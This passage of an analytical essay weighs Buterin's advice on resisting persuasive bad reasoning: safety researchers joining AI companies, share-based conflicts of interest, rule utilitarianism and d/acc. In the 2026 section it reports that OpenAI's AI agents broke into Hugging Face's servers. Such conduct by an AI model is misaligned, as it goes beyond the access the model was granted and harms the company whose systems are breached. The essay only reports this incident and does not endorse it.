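Joe Carlsmith chose to join the AI company Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He published unusually detailed reasons for the move on 3 November 2025, four days before Buterin's essay appeared. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety, and had written at length about AI systems that might seek power or deceive their makers.

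Carlsmith thought his background suited him to that work, and that he would learn how AI development happens in practice after years of writing about it from a distance. He also judged Anthropic, on balance, good for the world. A leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds, set standards for its rivals and support regulation with some authority. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he conceded that a fair comparison would have to include what its staff would do instead.

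He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but thought he could take the job even if the company did more harm than good. He wrote that an employee usually strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, but that a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. He knew safety researchers at worse companies who he thought were right to be there.

That step rules out most of the evidence that could count against his decision. If evidence that Anthropic is harmful would not settle the matter, only evidence about his own contribution could, and he is the person least able to judge that impartially. The step may still be correct, since a good doctor can do good in a bad prison. But the argument for working there has less galaxy brain resistance than the argument that Anthropic is good for the world, which outsiders can at least examine.

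Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, said Anthropic might play an important part in that, and held that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would let any company build superintelligence with current knowledge, and that the only viable reason to try is that others may do it anyway. This argument has the same form as inevitabilism, but Carlsmith also supported a global halt and noted that people can use the same reason to excuse wanting to be part of the excitement.

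He also listed ways the job could go wrong for him and for others. His new colleagues might shift his views, outsiders might read his move as an endorsement, and Anthropic was already absorbing a large share of the people who work on AI safety. He was wary of hoping that Anthropic would do the right thing at crippling cost to its business. Some of his precautions can be checked. Anthropic would need to approve only what he wrote about his work there, so he could publish freely on everything else, and he would treat losing the ability to write as a strong reason to leave. He didn't specify what Anthropic would have to do for him to conclude that joining had been a mistake.

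*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, however, argues that safety-minded researchers at AI companies considerably sped up AI and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. Its author says the post is not a balanced account.

In early 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had set stricter conditions for taking such a job. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a podcast interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he accepted safety roles at a company if the applicant had personally checked that the work was real safety work and would not make models more capable. He said anyone joining Anthropic should also be ready to quit immediately if asked to do something that was not actually good. He ruled out building frontier AI to gain influence or improve a CV, and told listeners not to trust themselves to carry out such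 plans. He doubted that many people remain unchanged after three years at a company.

Carlsmith's role seems to meet most of these conditions. Readiness to quit is the hardest to verify, because anyone who joins can sincerely claim it.

### Shares, friends and the right bags

A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares. The reader argued that someone whose judgement might lead the company to stop training or selling a model should not stand to lose a fortune as a result. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it, although a salary can bias judgement too. But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate much of it, and he also wanted security, freedom in his later career and the means to help his family. He decided to take the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more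 about the role.

The answer is candid, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Anyone deciding later whether to give up the shares would already own them, and might by then have plans for the money.

Another Anthropic employee said that the value of the shares hardly affected their decisions. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed in general, but considered other pressures far stronger, including their social circle, a stable and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing things outsiders don't. One commenter thought that even honourable people rationalize when the facts are ambiguous, and that this is why society tries to keep powerful people out of extreme conflicts of interest.

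"Bags" is crypto slang for the assets someone holds. Buterin uses it for any financial or social stake that distorts judgement, and he recommends holding the right ones. People's arguments tend to follow their stakes, so choosing good stakes at the start is easier than correcting the arguments later. For safety staff, the simplest version would be an all-cash salary. Carlsmith considered that policy and worried that paying safety staff less in total would drive good researchers into other roles.

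Giving the shares away does less to remove the financial incentive than it appears to. The second employee had made a binding pledge to give half of theirs to charity, and said that Anthropic matches donations by relatively early staff three to one, on up to half their shares. Suppose such an employee has shares worth $1 million and pledges half. If the match follows the value of the shares, charities would receive $2 million, and a 50 per cent fall in the company's value would cost them $1 million. The employee now has less of their own money at stake, but if they care about the charities, they have more reason than before to want Anthropic to prosper.

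Some effective altruists recommend almost the opposite of Buterin's remedy. They suggest that donors hold shares in AI companies, because if AI becomes more dangerous when those companies boom, the donors will have the most money when safety work needs it. This "mission hedging" makes sense for a donor with no say in what the companies do, but it gives someone who helps decide whether a model is safe to release a financial reason to approve it even if it isn't.

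### Two rules for a career

Buterin ends by recommending that people who want to help with AI safety avoid working for any company that speeds up progress on "fully-autonomous" frontier AI, and that they not live in the San Francisco Bay Area. *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance* singles out the first recommendation.

The employment rule applies to safety researchers at frontier companies no matter how useful their research is. It depends only on the employer, so it is hard to argue for an exception. But it would also have kept Carlsmith from his job, and if every researcher concerned about AI risk followed it, only people without those concerns would write the rules for Claude.

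An outside evaluator, who tests models for dangerous behaviour, can obey the rule and still do much of the same work. Evaluators also have bags, or incentives of their own, because they need companies to let them in and may soften a report to keep that access. The rule's wording seems to cover suppliers of training environments, the simulated tasks on which AI models practise. A supplier might claim to be exempt because it builds no frontier models, but the rule concerns companies that make progress faster, and good environments do that. The phrase "fully-autonomous" is easier to evade, because almost any company can say that its agents assist people.

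The exchange over shares supports the advice about where to live, odd as that advice may seem. One participant recalled the argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something distorts judgement more than owning shares does. Moving away removes some of that pressure, and anyone can check whether a person has moved. It is a crude remedy, since a company's staff bring its views with them to London or anywhere else, and living among AI pessimists would create a pressure of its own. People who leave also miss informal conversations that might reveal that a company is in trouble.

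Buterin's own interests are in Ethereum, which was worth about $450 billion when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, and he has built a reputation on decentralised technology. Neither rule requires an obvious sacrifice from him, and both steer talent away from the kind of large centralised companies he has long opposed. His fortune doesn't depend on a frontier AI company, so he is freer to criticise one. But that independence gives him no special insight into what an insider can achieve, and his confidence on that point deserves the same caution he asks for elsewhere.

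### What insiders achieved in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff.

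The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, and only insiders could have provided that evidence. It is weaker evidence that insiders can change what their employers do, because Anthropic's head signed it, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and its signatories weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, said the letter understated the danger, and that if engineers disagreed in a similar way about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that the letter had won so many important signatures because its wording was mild.

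In another letter that year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to give up more. They urged them not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how an insider's influence can end. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October that the company accused the researchers of passing information to an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI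 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, and their joint letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

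OpenAI has not said publicly which information it believes the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. If OpenAI is right, the three broke rules that limit what any insider can tell the public, and if they are right, an insider can lose their job for pressing a safety concern. Either way, the company decides how much an insider may do. But METR did publish a detailed report on the break-in in late August, the kind of public knowledge that people working from within hope to produce.

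Letters and dismissals don't show whether insiders have made AI safer. A decision that cost the company money, such as cancelling a training run or delaying a release by months, would be better evidence if records showed that safety staff had asked for it and commercial staff had opposed it. The evidence would be stronger if rivals with fewer safety staff had gone ahead in similar circumstances. It would also be evidence if a company supported a law that restricted its own most profitable plans, or kept employees who had publicly embarrassed it. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments counts against the insiders there, unless they can show that they won something more valuable in exchange.

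Someone considering a job at an AI company can write down beforehand what would make them leave. Enikolopov set such a condition for Russia's central bankers, arguing that they could no longer claim to be protecting 145 million Russians once the bank stopped fighting inflation and began to cover the government's deficits. An AI researcher could commit to leaving if the company releases a model over its own safety team's written objection, and give a signed copy of the commitment to a friend who works elsewhere.

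## Fixed rules, their critics, and defensive technology (d/acc)

Buterin's first remedy for galaxy-brained reasoning is to follow rules, and his second is better incentives. A researcher who writes down in advance what would make them quit has adopted a rule, but Buterin recommends rules much more widely. He means deontological rules, which state what a person will not do and hold even when breaking them seems to bring more good. His examples are not killing innocent people, not stealing and not defrauding anyone. He allows exceptions but sets a very high bar for them.

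If stealing is wrong because it usually hurts the victim more than it helps the thief, why not drop the fixed rule against it and simply avoid whatever does more harm than good? Buterin's answer to this old puzzle is that people rationalize too easily to be trusted with that calculation. Someone who thinks only consequences matter can accept this answer and become a rule utilitarian, who chooses rules by their overall consequences and then follows them in each case without recalculating.

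### When a rule beats judgement

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose people meet 1,000 tempting exceptions to some rule, and one in 100 is truly justified. Their judgement is biased but far from useless. They approve all ten of the justified exceptions and 20 per cent of the other 990, which is 198. The chance that an approved exception is justified is then

10 ÷ (10 + 198) ≈ 4.8 per cent.

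These people reject four out of five bad exceptions, but when they break the rule they are still wrong about 19 times in 20, because bad exceptions far outnumber good ones.

Whether they should stop using their judgement also depends on the stakes. If a justified exception does as much good as an unjustified one does harm, using judgement gains them 10 units and loses them 198, so following the rule is much better. Judgement would be better if each justified exception did more than about 20 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm, or if they approved fewer than about 1 per cent of unjustified exceptions.

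The share of tempting exceptions that are justified also matters. If it were a third, 71 per cent of the approved exceptions would be justified. Rigid rules therefore make much more sense for fraud and killing, where good exceptions are rare and mistakes are terrible, than for punctuality.

The example understates the risk of relying on judgement because it assumes people consider each exception only once. Someone who badly wants an exception will keep thinking up arguments for it unless they treat the question as closed. If each new argument for a bad exception has an independent one-in-five chance of persuading them, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), and only about 1 per cent of approved exceptions will be justified.

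A high bar for exceptions could mean requiring a second person's approval. Suppose a reviewer checks the 208 approved exceptions, of which 10 are justified and 198 are not, and passes nine of the justified ones and 5 per cent of the others. Nearly half of the exceptions that survive are then justified. But the reviewer must not share the first person's bias. A colleague who owns the same shares would probably approve most of the 198 again.

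The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 shows what a person can do without such rules. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist who took billions of dollars of his customers' deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he thought rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" couldn't be justified and that the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. He might have taken the money anyway, for ordinary reasons. But someone who kept the rule against stealing would not have needed to estimate how much good the deposits could do elsewhere.

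### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended a similar position in two posts from October 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* he suggested an evolutionary reason for the bias. A young revolutionary may sincerely believe that the tribe would be better off with him in charge, because such sincerity helped his ancestors win power. Once in power, he may use it to benefit himself, as they did. It can therefore make sense for people to follow a rule against cheating to gain power, even when cheating seems good for the tribe.

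Yudkowsky applied this to the thought experiment in which killing one innocent person would certainly save five. He replied that a human can't have the certainty it describes. He said an artificial mind that power doesn't tend to corrupt might be right to kill the one, but he refused to extend that answer to himself.

*Ethical Injunctions* deals with rules against doing something even when it is the right thing to do. That sounds contradictory, but Yudkowsky explained that a person in this situation really knows only that their brain has calculated that the act is right. If the act is terrible enough, a mistake in the calculation is more likely than a true exception. The numerical example uses the same reasoning.

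Yudkowsky and Buterin both defend rules by their consequences, but Yudkowsky's argument rests entirely on human error, so it wouldn't apply to a mind that didn't make such errors. Rule utilitarians have another argument that would still apply. People can lend money, sign contracts and share secrets only if they can predict how others will behave, and even a perfectly unbiased person is hard to deal with if they break a promise whenever they calculate that doing so would have better consequences.

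### Cheating when choosing the rules

A motivated reasoner can also choose convenient rules. The head of an AI company might sincerely adopt the rule "never let a less careful rival take the lead", which looks like a principle but permits nearly everything the company already wants to do. Choosing a rule before the temptation arises helps only if the person can't foresee which rule will suit them.

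People who invent their own principles may also be overconfident about them. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, a post on LessWrong, compares this to overconfidence in cryptography. Its author was once an intern at a large software company, where an employee had invented a random number generator and insisted on using it instead of a standard one. The intern soon broke it, despite having no experience in breaking such things, and the inventor gave up. Cryptographers learn from many such episodes to distrust their own designs. Philosophers rarely get such clear refutations, because they can accept a principle's absurd consequences instead of abandoning it, and they have no standard principles to fall back on.

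The post is about theories of what values are, which designers of AI systems might rely on. It doesn't discuss Buterin, but it suggests a reason to prefer his ordinary list of rules. One commenter noted that the main ethical theories agree about most everyday situations. People with opposed interests have also been looking for loopholes in the rule against fraud for thousands of years, so it is much harder to bend than a new principle. Age doesn't guarantee that a rule is good, since people also kept rules upholding slavery for thousands of years. Old rules are also least helpful in new situations. For example, "don't steal" gives little guidance on whether to publish the weights of an AI model.

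Rules can also conflict. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 might have accepted both "keep your employer's secrets" and "don't hide a danger from the public", and someone in that position may eventually have to break one of them. Prohibitions conflict less often than duties do, because someone can usually obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. This gives Buterin a practical reason to phrase his rules as prohibitions, but it also makes inaction look safer than it is. For example, a doctor who never treats anyone obeys a rule against harming patients but leaves sick people without care.

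A person who ranks the rules in advance can settle some conflicts between them. If they wait until a conflict arises to decide which rule is stronger, they are judging case by case again, with the same biases.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised the best-known objection in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He argued that if a rule exists to do good, keeping it when breaking it would clearly do more good is "rule worship". One response is to write the good exceptions into the rule. But David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that if we keep adding exceptions, the rule ends up recommending whatever would do the most good in each case, and rule utilitarianism becomes the calculation it was supposed to replace.

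The numerical example partly answers Smart. If people can't tell the ten good exceptions from the 198 bad ones they would also approve, refusing them all isn't rule worship, because it prevents far more bad exceptions than good ones. Smart is still right about cases where the exception is plainly justified to everyone, including people who have nothing to gain. For example, hardly anybody would object to someone stealing a stranger's car to drive a dying neighbour to hospital.

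Brad Hooker, a later rule utilitarian, deals with such cases in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) by including a rule to prevent disasters, which can override the others. This is close to Buterin's very high bar. But it gives the least protection in frontier AI, the field that worries Buterin most, because many people who build it believe that humanity's survival is at stake and so can invoke the disaster rule at any time. For the rule to restrain them, other people would have to agree that the disaster is real and that breaking another rule would prevent it.

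### The few direct replies

Rationalists and effective altruists have written little in direct reply to Buterin. On LessWrong, *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance* describes his first remedy as having principles that override "slick reasoning", but doesn't argue for or against it. The Effective Altruism Forum appears to have no substantial reply.

The most useful response is a short comment in a LessWrong thread about the risks of taking ideas seriously. The writer of the opening post warned that some ideas are wrong in ways that even very clever people can't detect, and that cleverness can make people more committed to them. The writer asked readers to imagine an oracle telling them that they could not distinguish a certain magic phrase from a compelling argument. They might then hesitate before giving all their money to the next person who persuaded them to.

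One commenter cited Buterin and advised care with arguments that rely heavily on longtermism or support concentrating power, since people can use both to justify nearly anything. Such arguments are convincing for a reason, so the commenter wanted readers to check whether the author has strong principles, how the author proposes to reach the goal, and what the plan would sacrifice, rather than dismiss the arguments. This advice is milder than a rule. It has a rule's main weakness without its strength, because a biased reader can make all three checks and still accept the argument.

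Elsewhere in the thread, one participant proposed a different defence, being virtuous and emotionally healthy. Another objected that people who overdo this are no longer fooled but also stop doing whole categories of things they should do. For example, someone too virtuous becomes a martyr, and someone who meditates too much may end up wanting nothing. The proposer was unsure whether the defence amounts to becoming selectively stupider, but hoped for improvements that don't reduce intelligence, such as being less neurotic. They added that even this might have a drawback if neurotic people were quicker to notice the risks of AI.

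The objection applies to Buterin's rules, though it wasn't aimed at them. His advice not to work for companies that speed up frontier AI excludes a whole category of jobs, some of which may be worth doing. How much that matters depends on how many are worth doing, which is the figure that most affected the result in the numerical example.

Others in the thread recommended quick feedback. For example, a person who tries sleeping in several short naps a day will soon find out if it is a bad idea. Someone replied that cults often survive a failed prophecy, sometimes with stronger faith. One participant guessed that in about 95 per cent of cases people put aside their judgement for emotional or social reasons rather than being taken in by an argument. If so, Buterin's second remedy matters more than his first.

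*Notes on dynamism power and virtue*, a rough post on the Effective Altruism Forum that predates Buterin's essay, describes its writer's own experience of the same tension. The writer felt drawn both to building capacity and making high-stakes trade-offs, and to humility, cooperation and norms that generalise well, and had been moving towards the second.

### d/acc, a programme for what to build

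An engineer who follows a prohibition knows which jobs to refuse, but not what to work on instead. Buterin had already proposed an answer in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he introduced d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. "Differential" means that people should speed up some technologies more than others. He thought too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping the group will behave well.

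The galaxy brain essay doesn't mention d/acc, so any link between them is an inference. But the essay's suggestion that Mechanize build partial automation that keeps people involved fits d/acc well. The suggestion is about which direction technology should take, while the usual debate is only about whether it should move faster or slower.

Buterin's central claim is that people govern themselves better where defence is easier than attack. Mountains protected the Swiss, who developed an unusually free and decentralised state, while on the Mongolian steppes people had to conquer or be conquered. Technology can change the landscape in this sense. He divides defence into four kinds:

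- protection against large physical threats, including local power and food supplies that would keep people alive if a war cut trade;
- protection against disease, such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air;
- cyber defence, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is;
- defence against false or manipulative information, where they may not agree.

Buterin prefers building protection to punishing harm partly because of a funding experiment. Gitcoin, a platform for supporting public projects, uses quadratic funding, in which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, scaled to fit the available money. A hundred people giving $1 each produce (100 × √1)² = $10,000 before scaling, while one person giving $100 produces (√100)² = $100, so many small donations count for far more than a single large one. Nielsen (2023) reports in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's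 techno-optimism* that some of the top earners in the fourth round were Twitter influencers whom others considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to support.

In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin considered what to do if dangerous AI arrives before the defences are ready. He favoured making people legally liable for harm their AI does. In case that proved too weak, he also suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, and the bodies could authorise either all of the chips or none.

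That last detail is a good example of a galaxy-brain-resistant rule, though Buterin did not present it as one. The bodies couldn't make an exception for a favoured company, however persuasive its argument, but they could still be persuaded to let everyone continue.

*Balance of Power* (December 2025) turned to concentrated power in general. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, Buterin warned that governments, companies and mass movements are all growing stronger because economies of scale now outpace the forces that used to check them. His remedies include requiring the powerful to let their technology spread, and "adversarial interoperability", which means making products that work with a dominant company's product without its permission, as makers of cheap ink cartridges do. More recently he has spoken of "sanctuary technology",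 which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes as systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

### Can anyone call their product defensive?

People can easily stretch the word "defensive" to cover offensive or dangerous activities. Most countries call the ministry that runs their wars a ministry of defence. A missile shield protects a country from attack but also lets it attack others with less fear of retaliation. A laboratory can make a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine.

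The same tool can be defensive or offensive depending on who uses it first. Suppose a program has 20 security holes and an AI tool finds 18 of them. If the program's makers run the tool first and fix what it finds, two holes remain, but if criminals run it first, they have 18 ways in. The tool's developer can truthfully call it defensive in either case.

An AI company can argue that the world needs the most powerful model to be in responsible hands, as a defense against everyone else's models. D/acc was meant to replace this plan, but the word "defensive" doesn't exclude it.

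Buterin's list of defensive technologies is harder to misuse than the word "defensive", as his list was for low-risk defi. Air filters, for example, would be hard to use in an attack on a city, and it is hard to build a parallel argument that makes them sound sinister. The first two kinds of defence include several products like this, but information defence includes far fewer, because a government that censors its critics will say it is protecting the public from lies.

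Money also tempts people to stretch the term "defensive". 80,000 Hours directed listeners of its interview with Buterin to a startup programme called "def/acc". Such programmes may well produce useful inventions, but once investors look for defensive technology, founders have a reason to describe whatever they are making as defensive.

"Decentralised" is easier to check, provided the speaker defines the word. In *The Meaning of Decentralization* (2017), Buterin distinguished the number of computers in a system from the number of people or organisations that control them. A company can run a service on 10,000 computers and switch it off with one decision. Anyone assessing a supposedly decentralised system can often count how many people would have to agree to change it, shut it down or take its users' money.

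A writer replying to Buterin on LessWrong in March 2025 identified another ambiguity. A technology can be decentralised in use but centralised in production, as with solar panels, which small groups can use but only large ones can manufacture. The writer also doubted that small groups can keep up at the frontier, because a large group can build everything a small one can and more.

The harder problem is that the meanings of "d" can conflict. Buterin's emergency brake on computing is defensive, but it would give three international bodies great power. Forcing companies to spread their technology is decentralising, but could also spread the means of attack. Someone who can choose which "d" counts in each case can defend either policy, so d/acc as a whole has less galaxy brain resistance than some of its parts. Ranking the aims in advance would help, for example by requiring any measure that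 centralises power to expire on a fixed date.

Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, praises d/acc for the same flexibility. He dislikes visions that reduce everything to one principle and thinks they work horribly in practice. His examples range from Marxism-Leninism to the techno-capitalism of people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He has a point, and it limits how much weight Buterin's test should get, because "maximise growth" is much harder to reinterpret than d/acc but is a worse guide to what to build.

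### Who would pay for it

Buterin says that maximising profit won't lead people to the right technologies, but Nielsen points out that Buterin doesn't specify how to change the market so that it would. Safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so companies supply too little of it. For example, clean air in a station protects every passenger, but few passengers would buy the filter. Nielsen mentions a price on carbon as the kind of change that might be needed. He also asks how much innovation a world that favours defence would have to give up, but doesn't answer.

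The LessWrong reply applied the point about incentives to a longer period. For d/acc to last, people must keep building only what fits its criteria, and others must keep approving of them for it, long after Buterin and his present followers are dead. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted for centuries, so a culture can do this, but it is extremely difficult. People in 2200 may well abandon d/acc if they can gain by doing so, so the writer would rather leave them incentives than a culture.

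Buterin should find this objection hard to dismiss, because his own second remedy assumes that incentives shape how people reason. Some of the measures he has proposed do change incentives. Legal liability would make careless developers pay for the damage they cause, and a law requiring clean air in public buildings would create a market for filters. Supporters would also have to keep defending such laws, because the companies that pay to comply would keep looking for arguments to repeal them.

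The same writer doubted that defence can win at all. It has always been easier to blow up a place than to keep it in order, and countries have often stayed safe by threatening to retaliate rather than by blocking attacks. While AI is improving quickly, a small lead in intelligence might also give an attacker an overwhelming advantage. These are serious objections to d/acc as a complete answer to advanced AI, but they are weaker against its particular projects, because a vaccine or a local power supply saves lives in an ordinary epidemic or blackout whether or not defence can win overall.
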